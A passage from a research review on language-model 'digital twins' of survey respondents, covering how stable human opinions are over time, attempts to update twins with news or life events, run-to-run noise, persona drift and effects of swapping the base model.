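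Age matters less consistently here than for personality. Of the 108 questions with some updating, 22 showed a clear difference by age, usually with more change among the young. On whether most people can be trusted, and on political ideology, the evidence of updating disappeared after age 30. But on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more, perhaps because the young had not yet had to think about the subject. Edelmann and colleagues found that, on more than 80% of the GSS questions, lasting change accounted for a smaller share of the variation among college graduates than among people without degrees, although most of the differences were small.

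### Whether to average old answers or replace them

If people's dispositions are settled, an answer from four years ago is as informative as one from two years ago, and a twin improves by having both. If those dispositions are changing, old answers are misleading, and the twin should use the latest one.

Most opinions lie in between. In the worked example, the person's latest answer, now two years old, has a correlation of 0.70 with her next one. Averaging it with her answer from two years earlier raises the correlation to 0.74, so discarding the older answer would make the prediction worse. On a question with the same reliability but a two-year stability of only 0.70, the latest answer alone predicts slightly better than the average, with a correlation of 0.52 against 0.51. Most GSS opinions are above the break-even point, which is a two-year stability of about 0.77 and is lower for noisier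 questions.

The calculation applies to the numbers themselves, but a language model that finds two conflicting answers in its prompt may not average them. Nobody seems to have tested whether twins given several dated answers to the same question weigh them sensibly.

### Moral judgements over days and weeks

People tend to expect moral judgements to be steadier than political opinions, and to think someone inconsistent if they condemn an act one week and approve of it the next. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tested the stability of moral judgements with six dilemmas in which an agent can save five people by causing one person's death. They asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to rate from 1 to 7 whether the agent should do it. Six to eight days later they asked again, changing the characters' names so that people were less likely to remember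 the stories.

The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Reversal rates ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas, and the average reversal was three and a half points. 54% of people reversed themselves on at least one dilemma, so the reversals did not come from just a few erratic participants.

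Most of this seems to be fluctuation. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing a dilemma. When 241 of the participants returned for a third week, those who had changed a judgement before were more likely to change it again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as evidence that the first changes did not last. However, someone who is still making up her mind may also change twice, so a better test would be whether people went back to their first answer. Between the second and third weeks, the correlation was higher, at 0.74, and the reversal rate fell to 12%.

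Judgements about the dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas are artificial. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies of a widely used questionnaire on general moral principles. Retest correlations for its five scales ran from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in the other. In a separate comparison in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that judgements about dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two moral questionnaires.

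Two or three answers per person are too few to distinguish indecision from a slip. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected far more in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how long they had waited and how many years they stood to gain. Six of the choices recurred, with the patients' positions on the screen and the order of the details shuffled. In the larger of the two experiments, the analysis covered 52 people, each of whom saw the six repeated choices twice per session.

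People gave their own most common answer more than 99% of the time on the three choices where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones, where some individuals split evenly between the two patients. Unstable answers took longer than stable ones and were more common when a person's other choices implied that she valued the two patients almost equally. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation, and people seem instead to waver when the decision is close.

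These percentages measure how often a person's answers match their most frequent one, so they cannot fall below 50% and are not reversal rates. If the answers are independent, two answers by the same person to a controversial choice would disagree about 19% of the time, after allowing for differences between people. This is close to the rate for the least stable dilemmas.

Boerstler and colleagues also ran what amounts to a test of very simple twins. They trained a separate statistical model on each session of a person's choices and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, while models of different people, trained on all their sessions, agreed on 73%. Models trained the same way on an artificial chooser that always applied the same rules agreed on 89%. They fell short of 100% because they had too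 few choices to learn from. Most of the gap between 80% and 89% presumably comes from people's inconsistency, so a twin trained on one session would partly copy how the person happened to choose that day.

Neither study lasted longer than about two weeks, so they measure noise much better than ageing. The GSS panels provide some evidence over longer periods. They show some lasting change in views on premarital sex and on abortion in cases of rape or poverty, among other topics, although few people changed their views in any one panel.

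### Risk preferences

Researchers measure people's willingness to take risks in two main ways. In self-reports, people say how willing they are to take risks, or how often they do things such as gambling or drinking heavily. In behavioural tasks, they make choices, for example between a sure payment and a lottery with a larger prize. Bagaïni and colleagues compared the two in a meta-analysis of panel data and found that self-reports were more stable over time, though stability varied considerably with the kind of risk and the person's age. They also found that different measures agreed poorly with one another.

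The poor agreement between stated risk preferences and lottery choices is arguably the bigger problem for a twin. If a person's stated appetite for risk is a poor guide to which lottery she will choose, a twin can reproduce her statements accurately for years and still be no use for predicting her choices, and updating it with more recent self-reports would not help.

Noise in the tasks probably explains part of the instability in risk preferences, since a handful of choices between lotteries gives only a rough measure of anyone's attitude to risk. Other behavioural measures have the same problem. In the economic games that Park and colleagues used, most of which concern sharing and trust, predicting people's later decisions from their earlier ones gave an error only a quarter smaller than predicting the average for everyone. For personality, using an earlier questionnaire reduced the error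 by more than half. Twins therefore fail on such tasks partly because the tasks are poor measures of anything that stays the same for two weeks.

### The domains compared

The first four rows of the table all give true-score stability over two years, so they can be compared with one another. The figures for traits and values are converted from rates measured over other periods. The remaining rows still contain measurement noise and use different measures over different intervals, so their order is only approximate.

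| Domain | Measured stability | Interval | Noise removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, most stable third of GSS questions | Correlation of 0.96 or more | 2 years | Yes |
| Personality traits and basic values in adults | Correlation of about 0.96 | 2 years (converted) | Yes |
| Opinions, middle third | Correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 | 2 years | Yes |
| Opinions, least stable third | Correlation of 0.69 to 0.92 | 2 years | Yes |
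| Kidney choices, uncontroversial | Over 99% match the person's usual choice | 2 weeks | No |
| Kidney choices, controversial | 86% to 88% match the person's usual choice | 2 weeks | No |
| Moral dilemmas | 86% do not switch sides; correlation of 0.66 | 6 to 8 days | No |
| Policy questions in Converse's panel | 65% on the same side, against 50% by chance | About 2 years | No |
| Risk preferences | Self-reports more stable than behavioural tasks | Varies | No |

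Judgements about moral dilemmas have a retest correlation of only 0.66 after a week, largely because of noise in people's answers. This can't be compared directly with the 0.69 for the most changeable opinions after two years, which should contain no noise. If judgements about dilemmas change as slowly as the average GSS opinion, their retest correlation would fall only from 0.66 to about 0.62 over two years. The low correlation after one week is therefore not a reason to collect new data for the twins every month, since the new answers would be just as noisy.

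## Whether a twin can be moved forward in time without asking the person

New answers from the source person cost money and contain noise, so an operator might try to bring a twin up to date without them. The prompt could give today's date, summarise the news since the interview, or mention that the person has retired. The base model would then have to infer how that person's answers have changed. This is reasonable to try, because language models have learned a lot about how people react to elections, recessions and new jobs.

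### The forecast to beat

The simplest forecast is persistence, which assumes that nothing has changed. If a woman said in September that business conditions would be good, persistence predicts that she will say the same in November. An updating method is worth using only if it is more accurate than persistence, which is difficult because most opinions change slowly. For a question she has never answered, there is no earlier answer to repeat, so the updating method is compared with the static twin's answer instead.

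Unusually high and low answers are partly noise, so a person's next answer tends to be closer to the average even if no event has changed their view. Persistence ignores this, while a mean-reversion forecast moves every answer part of the way towards the group's average. If the average and the spread of answers stay the same, the typical error of persistence is the spread of individual changes, which is 0.77 standard deviations at a retest correlation of r = 0.70. The typical error of mean reversion is √(1 − r²), or 0.71, which is 8% smaller, and the forecast uses no information about what has happened. An updated twin could therefore beat persistence just by giving less extreme answers, so a fair test needs to compare the twin with both forecasts.

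### Telling the twin the date

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested whether adding dates and events to the prompt improves a twin's answers. They used COVID-Dynamic, a longitudinal dataset of 16 surveys of Americans taken between April 2020 and January 2021. In the main comparison, twins built on four base models predicted answers from the 8 August 2020 survey that they had not been shown. Some prompts included the correct date, a summary of the pandemic at that time, or both. Others described an invented "BEIGUO pandemic", sometimes with a date moved into the past or future.

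The prompts made almost no difference. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, and the ranges for a Gemma and a Qwen model were just as narrow. Only the fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, did slightly worse with the invented pandemic or a past date. Correct dates and context did not consistently improve accuracy across all 16 surveys. The models could usually identify the date and events when asked, so Zhang and Ma conclude that the models registered the cues but gave them little weight.

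The date may have made little difference simply because each twin's persona data already included the participant's other answers from the same survey. The experiment shows that a date adds little to a twin built from current answers, but not whether it would help one built from old answers. Researchers could test this by building twins from the April answers and having them predict the August ones, with and without the date. The test with an invented pandemic is more informative, because a false event should have misled any model that relied heavily on such cues, and three of the four models were unaffected.

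### Telling the twin about a life event

An event in the person's own life should be more informative about her than the date. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 invented personas a Big Five questionnaire, described one of 11 life events to them, had them reflect on it in the first person, and then repeated the questionnaire. The main analysis covered 11 base models. Because the personas don't copy real individuals, the researchers compared their changes with average changes in real people. They took the expected directions from Specht (2017) and the typical sizes from a meta-analysis by Bühler and colleagues (2024). They also drew on a 2018 article by Bleidorn, Hopwood and Lucas, and acknowledge that the human ranges are coarse.

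Research on humans shows a clear direction of change for 27 of the 55 combinations of event and trait. The personas typically moved in that direction in 14 of the 27 and in the opposite direction in 13, about what chance would produce. The table shows the results for conscientiousness as the median percentage of personas across models.

| Life event | Change in people | Personas that rose | Personas that fell |
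|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation | Rise | 35% | 17% |
| First job | Rise | 58% | 7% |
| Promotion | Rise | 69% | 5% |
| Unemployment | Fall | 45% | 10% |
| Retirement | Fall | 64% | 7% |
| Birth of a child | Fall | 33% | 22% |
| Chronic illness | Fall | 33% | 17% |

Every model got retirement wrong. People become less conscientious after they retire, according to a 2019 study by Schwaba and Bleidorn that Wang and colleagues cite, but most of the personas became more conscientious. After each of the 11 events, more personas rose than fell in conscientiousness, and more fell than rose in openness. The models seem to respond the same way to any major event, which happens to be right for a first job or a promotion.

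The comparison of sizes is less convincing. The effects Bühler and colleagues found correspond to changes of about 0.035 to 0.14 points on the five-point scale, and only 11% to 16% of the personas' changes fell in that range. But the range describes group averages, and individuals vary much more. If people's measured changes, including noise, have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, fewer than one real person in ten would show a change within that range.

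Wang and colleagues also argue that the personas react too much alike. The personas' changes typically had a standard deviation of 0.19 points, against a human benchmark of 0.5 to 0.8. That benchmark appears to describe how much people differ on a trait, not how much they change. With a yearly true-score stability of 0.98 and a trait standard deviation of 0.7 points, real changes over a year would have a standard deviation of only 0.14. Major events may well produce more varied changes than an ordinary year, but 0.19 is not obviously too small.

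The events in the experiment did have an effect. In a follow-up with eight models, scores moved by 0.10 to 0.24 points on average after an event and by 0.03 to 0.08 when the personas took the questionnaire twice without one. The comparison is necessary because a persona's answers can change even when nothing has happened to it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that several standard kinds of persona on a Qwen model switched sides on a question in 15% to 18% of cases between two identical runs, compared with 8% of people asked ten days apart.

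However, when Wang and colleagues gave the personas practical decisions to make, changes in their trait scores were only weakly related to changes in their decisions, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.105 depending on the model. An agent told that its user has become a father might therefore describe him differently but still make the same choices.

Even a perfect correction for the average effect of an event would barely improve a twin's trait scores. It would move a score by at most 0.14 points, while the best prompted twins of Park and colleagues had an average error of 0.47 points when new. Knowing how the particular person reacted would be more useful, but an experiment with invented personas cannot test whether a model can predict that.

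### Forecasts over six days and over decades

Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, studied smaller and faster changes. One model wrote daily stories about 300 invented employees over six workdays, and 34 models then rated how engaged, creative and trusting each employee felt, and how safe they felt speaking up. In 73% of cases, the day's circumstances moved these ratings in the same direction as in research on people. But the correlations between circumstances and ratings were only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in people.

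Vaid and Whillans found that neither larger models nor different prompts strengthened the link, and they attribute the weakness to the simulation process as a whole. The stories could also be the cause. All 34 models rated the same ones, so if the writing conveyed the day's circumstances only faintly, every model would show the same weak correlations. Vaid and Whillans say that tracking how specific real people change is harder and requires data from those people.

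*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real people's histories from Americans' Changing Lives, a panel study that questioned the same adults six times between 1986 and 2019. The researchers gave each model a participant's earlier answers, including those to the same question, and had it predict the 2019 answer. The best of 35 models got 65% right. The researchers estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times more computing power in training, and that accuracy would never exceed about 77%.

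The best model's 65% accuracy is hard to interpret because Ziems and colleagues do not report how often people repeated their previous answer. In the example they print, a participant reports attending religious services "less than once a month" in both 2011 and 2019, so repeating the 2011 answer would have been correct. If 65% of participants gave the same answer again, predicting no change would have been as accurate as the best model.

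The 77% ceiling is also doubtful. The researchers fitted a straight line relating accuracy to loss, a measure that falls as a model assigns more probability to the correct answers. The ceiling appears to be the accuracy on that line at zero loss. But a model with zero loss would assign 100% probability to every correct answer and score 100%, so the line cannot hold all the way to zero loss. The real limit depends on how predictable people are. The tests also covered only models of up to 70 billion parameters, without the later training that makes them assistants, and Ziems and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to frontier reasoning models.

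Another approach is to train a model on how lives usually unfold. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model on panel members' life events to forecast later events from earlier ones. A forecaster like this could learn that conscientiousness falls after retirement from data, instead of relying on the base model's assumptions.

### Giving twins the news during an election

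The most direct test of updating followed real people through the American midterm elections of November 2026. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) built ConsumerSim, which simulates how households change their view of the economy as news arrives. In a preregistered study, they asked Americans the five questions behind the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index, which cover the household's finances over the past and coming year, business conditions over the next one and five years, and whether it is a good time to buy large household items.

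The three survey waves opened on 25 September, 23 October and 20 November. Of the 1,999 people who took part in the first, 1,034 answered all five questions in every wave. The first four-week interval was fairly quiet. The second included the elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress, and a fall in share prices. The base model's training data ended before the first wave, so the model could not have memorised the outcome.

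Lin and colleagues built a twin of each participant from first-wave data alone: demographic facts, financial circumstances and answers to the five questions. For each interval, the model received two undated summaries of economic figures and headlines from four weeks apart, in random order. For each question, it judged which summary looked better for that household and whether the difference was large, small or absent. A fixed rule converted this judgement into a probability that the person would change her answer, starting from 30% for a large difference, 2.25% for a small one and zero for none. ConsumerSim therefore keeps the person's previous answer by default and can change it only when the model finds a difference between the summaries.

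The comparison between summaries was essential. When Lin and colleagues had the simulated households rate a single month directly, in tests on past months, the typical error in the national index rose from 3.8 points to 24.5. They think direct ratings reflect the model's existing beliefs about the period. An operator who adds the news to a twin's prompt and asks the question again is using a method closer to direct rating than to comparison.

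### Groups moved as predicted

The twins predicted well how the gaps between groups would change. Across 14 comparisons, the predicted and observed changes over eight weeks correlated at 0.93, and the predicted direction was right in 13. The table shows, in index points, the five gaps that changed significantly.

| Gap in sentiment | Observed change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats minus Republicans | +11.2 | +18.3 |
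| Democrats minus Independents | +7.6 | +10.9 |
| Stockholders minus others | −5.2 | −7.8 |
| At least six months' savings minus less than one month's | −7.7 | −6.4 |
| Men minus women | −5.3 | −3.6 |

Persistence predicts zero for every gap, and ConsumerSim was closer in all five. However, the correlation of 0.93 makes the forecasts look more precise than they were, because correlation doesn't measure errors of scale. The predicted change between Democrats and Republicans, for example, was 63% too large. Without the three comparisons that involve party, the correlation was 0.77. Anyone who follows American politics could also have guessed that Democrats would become relatively more optimistic after winning Congress.

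An election probably made the task easier. In 41 past months with major events, the correlation between simulated and official changes in group gaps averaged only 0.34, although part of the shortfall must come from sampling noise in the official figures. Removing the descriptions of how each household's identity and finances connect it to the economy lowered the correlation to 0.09 but did not change the error in the national index, so forecasting the national average apparently requires very little information about individuals.

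The forecasts for the whole population were also more accurate than persistence over six months. Lin and colleagues ran the simulation for that long without resetting it to the published index, and its typical error was 6.8 points, compared with 8.5 for persistence. On this evidence, news can bring the average of a large group of twins closer to current opinion for at least half a year.

### Individuals mostly did not

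The same twins were nearly useless for predicting which people would change. Lin and colleagues measured this with a partial correlation between predicted and observed changes, controlling for each person's starting sentiment so that mean reversion does not count as success. Over eight weeks, the correlation was 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. It is unlikely to be luck, because it was higher than in 999 of 1,000 random reassignments of the predictions among people with similar starting points. The correlation was 0.005 in the quiet interval and 0.059 in the one with the election.

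The next table compares forecasts of how much each person changed over eight weeks. The mean-reversion forecast and the two regressions, which are ordinary statistical models, were fitted using other participants' later answers.

| Forecast | Typical error, in index points | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 29.1 | None |
| ConsumerSim | 27.7 | 0.089 |
| ConsumerSim with psychological traits | 28.1 | 0.040 |
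| Mean reversion | 25.1 | None |
| Regression on demographics and finances | 25.4 | 0.034 |
| Regression with psychological traits added | 24.9 | 0.168 |

ConsumerSim reduced error by 5% relative to persistence, but mean reversion, which uses no news, reduced it by 14%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ConsumerSim because the mean-reversion forecast also used the shift in the panel's average, which nobody could have known in September. Still, an operator could estimate the reversion towards the average from an ordinary retest.

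Some of ConsumerSim's advantage over persistence may also come from mean reversion. A person who has given the most favourable answer can only move down, so the rule that changes answers tends to make extreme ones more moderate. The correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.30 before Lin and colleagues allowed for people's starting points.

The regressions show that ConsumerSim did not use all the information in the first survey about who would change. Adding traits such as optimism and perceived income risk raised the regression's partial correlation to 0.168. When the researchers added the same traits to the twins' prompts, the twins did worse. The base model evidently did not capture how these traits relate to changes in sentiment, whereas the regression could estimate the relationship from data.

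People's own consistency suggests why individual changes are so hard to predict. On each question, between 68% and 85% of participants gave exactly the same answer four weeks later. The average over the five questions was 73.5% in the quiet interval and 73.7% in the one with the election and the fall in share prices. If the news had caused most changes of answer, more people should have changed in the second interval. Most changes were therefore probably noise, or came from private circumstances that no headline mentions. (People may also become more consistent as they get used to a survey, which could have hidden some reaction to the election.)

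Group forecasts can still succeed because noise and private circumstances largely cancel out in an average. The gap between Democrats and Republicans changed by 11 points, while individuals typically moved by 29. Even a perfect forecast of that gap would account for only about 4% of the variation in individual changes (a correlation of roughly 0.19). The twins could therefore be almost right about the parties but predict very little about how a particular voter changed.

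Updating may work better for people who follow the news. The partial correlation was 0.107 among participants who followed economic news at least weekly and −0.012 among the rest. Lin and colleagues had expected this, and it makes sense that headlines affect only people who see them. But the second group had only 222 people, and a difference this size could easily arise by chance. The predicted changes in sentiment also did not predict participants' spending on durable goods or their plans to buy a car, which matter more to most companies than sentiment does.

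An operator can also correct a group of twins with published statistics. In its tests on past months, ConsumerSim started with interviews that were at least a year old and changed as few answers as possible until the totals matched the previous month's official index. This makes the average right, but the choice of whose answers to change is partly guesswork. That may not matter to a company that reports how Democrats as a group feel about the economy. But an agent acting for one Democrat would treat her as more optimistic because other Democrats had become so, with almost no evidence that she had changed her mind.

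## Changes that come from the model and not from the person

A twin's answers can change even when the source person and the persona data have not. The base model generates text partly at random, so two runs of the same twin may give different answers. The persona may also fade during a long conversation, and the supplier may replace the model. An operator who compares last year's answers with this year's can easily mistake any of these effects for a change in the person's views.

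### Two runs of the same twin

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then draws one. If a twin's probabilities on a yes-or-no question are 60% and 40%, two independent runs will disagree 48% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The psychologist Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that a model at temperature zero always picks the most likely word. This makes its answers almost perfectly repeatable, but they may not represent how the model behaves in ordinary use.

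Park and colleagues ran the twins of 200 participants twice on Claude Opus 5.5, with identical settings, and compared the results with the same participants' retest.

| Measure | Interview twins, two runs | Combined twins, two runs | The people, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, General Social Survey (GSS) | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| Same answer, Big Five questions | 92% | 91% | 58% |
| Same choice, economic games | 89% | 87% | 53% |

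These twins give the same answer when asked again far more often than people do, but that depends on the base model. The earlier interview twins, which ran on GPT-4o with a more elaborate prompt, repeated their GSS answers 79% of the time, compared with 81% for the people they copied.

If an operator runs the GPT-4o twins in June and again in December with the same persona data, about 21 answers in 100 will differ. A company could then report that a fifth of its customers' answers had changed, although nobody had asked the customers anything. The figure would look plausible because real people change about as many answers in two weeks. Like the noise in people's answers, this variation doesn't grow with time, so running the twins twice on the same day shows how much of the apparent change is noise.

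Noise also makes a twin less accurate. On ordered questions, the GPT-4o interview twins had a latent correlation of 0.51 with their source people, which rose to 0.65 when Park and colleagues corrected for noise in both sets of answers. Since people's retest correlation was 0.76, the correction implies a reliability of about 0.81 for the twins. Averaging many runs of each twin should then raise the correlation from 0.51 to about 0.57. That gain is nearly twice the loss expected from two years of ageing at a stability of 0.94.

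### When noise passes for realism

Some of this noise comes from attempts to make personas more lifelike. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, standard personas on a Qwen model switched sides about twice as often between runs as people did over ten days. These personas copied people's demographic and political profiles, not their individual survey answers. Their opinions also followed party lines too closely. Researchers commonly try to loosen that link by raising the temperature, adding a life story or telling the model that real people hold mixed views.

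These remedies worked mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. Random answers weaken every correlation, including the excessive ones between unrelated political issues, so the simulated public looked more human. The study measured how far the simulated correlations were from the human ones. The distance was 1.46 to 1.87 for the standard personas at their best settings, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people. It rose to between 2.24 and 2.54 when the researchers forced several of the personas to answer consistently.

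The proposed alternative gives each persona lasting differences from its party on particular issues, such as being more conservative than other Democrats on climate policy. It then sharpens the answer probabilities by raising them to a power and rescaling. At the setting the researchers chose, a 60% to 40% split becomes about 94% to 6%, so two runs disagree 12% of the time instead of 48%. After an adjustment to match the overall survey results, these personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human rate of 8.1%.

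The same settings made personas on another model, Gemma, far too consistent. The new personas switched sides in only 0.4% of cases, and all but one of the other kinds of persona also switched less often than people did. A company that used such personas to test whether customers would stick with a choice would overestimate how often they would.

Excess consistency can also make twins seem more accurate than they are. Park's combined twins gave the wrong answer to about 27 GSS questions in 100 but changed only about 5 answers between runs, so at least 22 of the 27 errors must have recurred. An operator who trusted any answer that came up twice would have accepted all of those repeated errors. The economic games were a more extreme case, because the twins repeated 87% to 89% of their choices, yet within each game their choices had an average correlation of only 0.11 with those of their source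 people.

### A repeatable sample that does not match people

*Consistently Wrong*, a post on a research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), summarises a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr that measured both repeatability and accuracy. They ran a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with three samples of real people and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study had 11,648 observations and covered 123 survey variables.

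The researchers compared three ways of producing synthetic respondents. The simplest method, generating a whole batch from one prompt, passed the tests of consistency between waves at an average rate of 0.59. Generating the respondents one after another raised the rate to 0.75. A two-stage method, creating a varied set of personas and then expanding it into a larger sample, reached 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for the human samples. But average agreement between synthetic and human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all conditions, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved consistency.

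The human samples agreed with one another at 0.87, so if the two scores are comparable, ordinary differences between samples cannot explain the poor match. In that case, the synthetic respondents must have been wrong in much the same way each week. Their demographics and broad preferences were fairly repeatable, but their perceptions of the products and the relationships between variables were less so. Companies are more likely to need these less repeatable results, because they already know basic facts about their customers, such as their approximate ages.

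The study used invented respondents, so it doesn't show how well twins of real people would have done, but it does show why stability is a poor substitute for fidelity. Lin compares the problem to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where it gives a steady reading at the top of its scale but little information about the temperature. A twin that always chose the most common answer would have perfect retest agreement while containing no information about its source person.

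### Personas that fade during a conversation

Unlike random variation, drift within a conversation has a direction. *Stable Personas* tested for drift using personas with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Seven base models played the personas in 1,370 conversations, each lasting 18 turns, with a partner that asked simple questions and expressed no opinions. At three points, the personas filled in an ADHD questionnaire about themselves, and three language models without access to the persona instructions rated the conversation so far. The questionnaire and the ratings were both scored from 0 to 36.

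| Persona and source of score | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ADHD, self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Strong ADHD, observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate ADHD, self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate ADHD, observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

The self-reports barely changed, while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the strong persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. The steady self-reports are weak evidence that the persona is stable, because the model still has the persona description in its context when it fills in the questionnaire. It can base its answers on that description even if its behaviour in the conversation no longer matches it.

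The falling ratings also have several possible explanations. The conversation may have moved to topics that gave the persona fewer chances to show its symptoms, or the bland partner may have given it little to react to. The observers may judge long transcripts differently from short ones, and they agreed with one another less as the conversations went on. Five psychologists confirmed that the models' ratings were sound, but only on 20 short accounts of a working day, which is weak evidence that the ratings of 18-turn conversations are sound too.

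On the other hand, the ratings may understate the decline. Each one covered the whole conversation up to that point, so the rating at turn 18 still included the first six turns. If the observers weighted all turns equally, the strong persona would have scored 17.5 in the first six turns, 13.1 in the next six and 11.4 in the last six. The decline would then be 6.1 points instead of 3.5, most of it by turn 12. Rating each six-turn block separately, in shuffled order, would test this and remove the effect of transcript length.

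The base model made a considerable difference. For the strong persona, observers' ratings fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 but by only 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the moderate persona, they rose slightly with Gemini 3 Pro. Drift can also make a persona easier to recognise. *Point of Order* (2025) compared how easily early and late turns in long simulations of civic deliberation could be attributed to the right speaker. Fine-tuning reduced the average change on this measure from 0.128 to 0.080, with improvements in 12 of 18 comparisons. With fine-tuned models, later turns were often easier to attribute than earlier ones, perhaps because a longer transcript looked more like the training data.

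Twins that answer surveys a few questions at a time have little opportunity to drift. In the other experiment in *Stable Personas*, differences between separate conversations under identical conditions accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores, so starting a new conversation probably restores the persona. An agent that negotiates or dates on a user's behalf has more opportunity to drift. It may also remember past conversations, in which case a new one would not fully reset it.

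### A half-life for personas

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, propose a way to measure how long a persona lasts. They start with a persona adherence score, which is the product of three terms:

adherence score = (1 − refusal rate) × (1 − frame-break rate) × adherence in valid answers

A refusal is a question the model will not answer, and a frame break is a remark such as "As an AI language model". Adherence, the last term, measures from 0 to 1 how well the remaining answers fit the assigned persona. A persona with 2% refusals, 3% frame breaks and an adherence of 0.90 would score 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 0.86.

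The half-life is the first point at which the average score has fallen to half its starting value or less:

half-life = smallest t for which average score(t) ≤ ½ × average score(0)

Here t counts steps of the simulation or rounds of interaction. In the example, the half-life is the time the score takes to fall to 0.43. This half-life, unlike that of a radioactive substance, doesn't assume that the score falls by the same proportion in each period. A persona that settles at 60% of its starting score never reaches its half-life.

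Taillandier and colleagues expect the half-life to depend on how much text the model can hold before it has to summarise, at least for agents that rely only on prompts and conversation, but they have not measured any half-lives. After that point, the agent retrieves fragments of its history and summarises earlier summaries, and they suggest that different personas may collapse towards the model's default character. This is plausible, but the decline in *Stable Personas* appeared within 18 turns, which current models can hold in full. Loss of text therefore cannot be the only cause of drift, unless the decline came from the ratings themselves.

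Half is also a very lenient threshold for a twin. The observers' ratings of the strong persona fell by 20% in twelve turns, which would be a serious loss for an agent acting on someone's behalf but is far less than the 50% drop that defines a half-life. A company could instead count the turns until the twin's score falls below 90% of its starting value.

The score also measures fidelity to the persona, not to any human, as Taillandier and colleagues stress. A twin built from the wrong person's interview could keep a perfect score indefinitely. So could a static twin whose source person has changed, because it would still match the old persona data.

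### Replacing the base model

In the main comparison by Park and colleagues, switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy on the GSS by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the persona data. Other properties of the twins also changed, but not all of them improved. In the table, a spread of 1 would mean that the twins' answers varied as much as people's.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
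|---|---|---|
| Spread of GSS answers, demographic twins | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Spread of GSS answers, interview twins | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Spread of GSS answers, combined twins | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Typical overstatement of experimental effects, interview twins | 3.3 times | 5.2 times |

An operator who switched demographic twins from the first model to the second would see the spread of opinion shrink by a quarter and might conclude that the public was reaching a consensus. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) credits Bisbee and colleagues with an early warning, in 2024, that generated survey answers can misrepresent the variation in a population and its subgroups. As the table shows, a newer model can reproduce less of that variation than an older one.

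Some of the improvement in accuracy may come from less randomness in the model's answers. After correcting for each model's randomness, Park and colleagues could not distinguish the two models on the GSS. Opus 5.5's most likely answers may have been no more accurate than GPT-4o's, but it gave them more consistently. If so, an operator could have gained much of the benefit by running the old twins several times and combining their answers.

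The comparison changed the prompt as well as the model, so Park and colleagues ran a smaller test with a fixed prompt. They gave the interviews of 50 participants to a series of OpenAI models. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, reaching 70%, the same as Opus 5.5 for those participants. The gain was 7.9 points on civil liberties, crime and race but only 2.5 on spending and politics. After an upgrade, a simulated person can therefore appear to have changed their opinions much more on some subjects than on others.

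A new model can also change many more answers than the net gain in accuracy suggests. If it corrects 12 wrong answers in 100 but gets 7 previously correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by five points but 19 answers change. Others may change from one wrong option to another. An operator who tracks opinion over time could mistake any of these changes, including the corrections, for a real change of opinion.

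Switching to a model from another supplier can distort group differences even more. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* gave the same demographic profiles to three models and asked each the same political questions. Party identification explained 3.2 times as much of the variation in answers with Qwen as it does among people, 4.3 times as much with Gemma and 7.6 times as much with GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform. Even so, an operator who switched from Qwen to GPT-6.1 Sol would have seen the gap between Democrats and Republicans widen by about a fifth without any change in voters' views.

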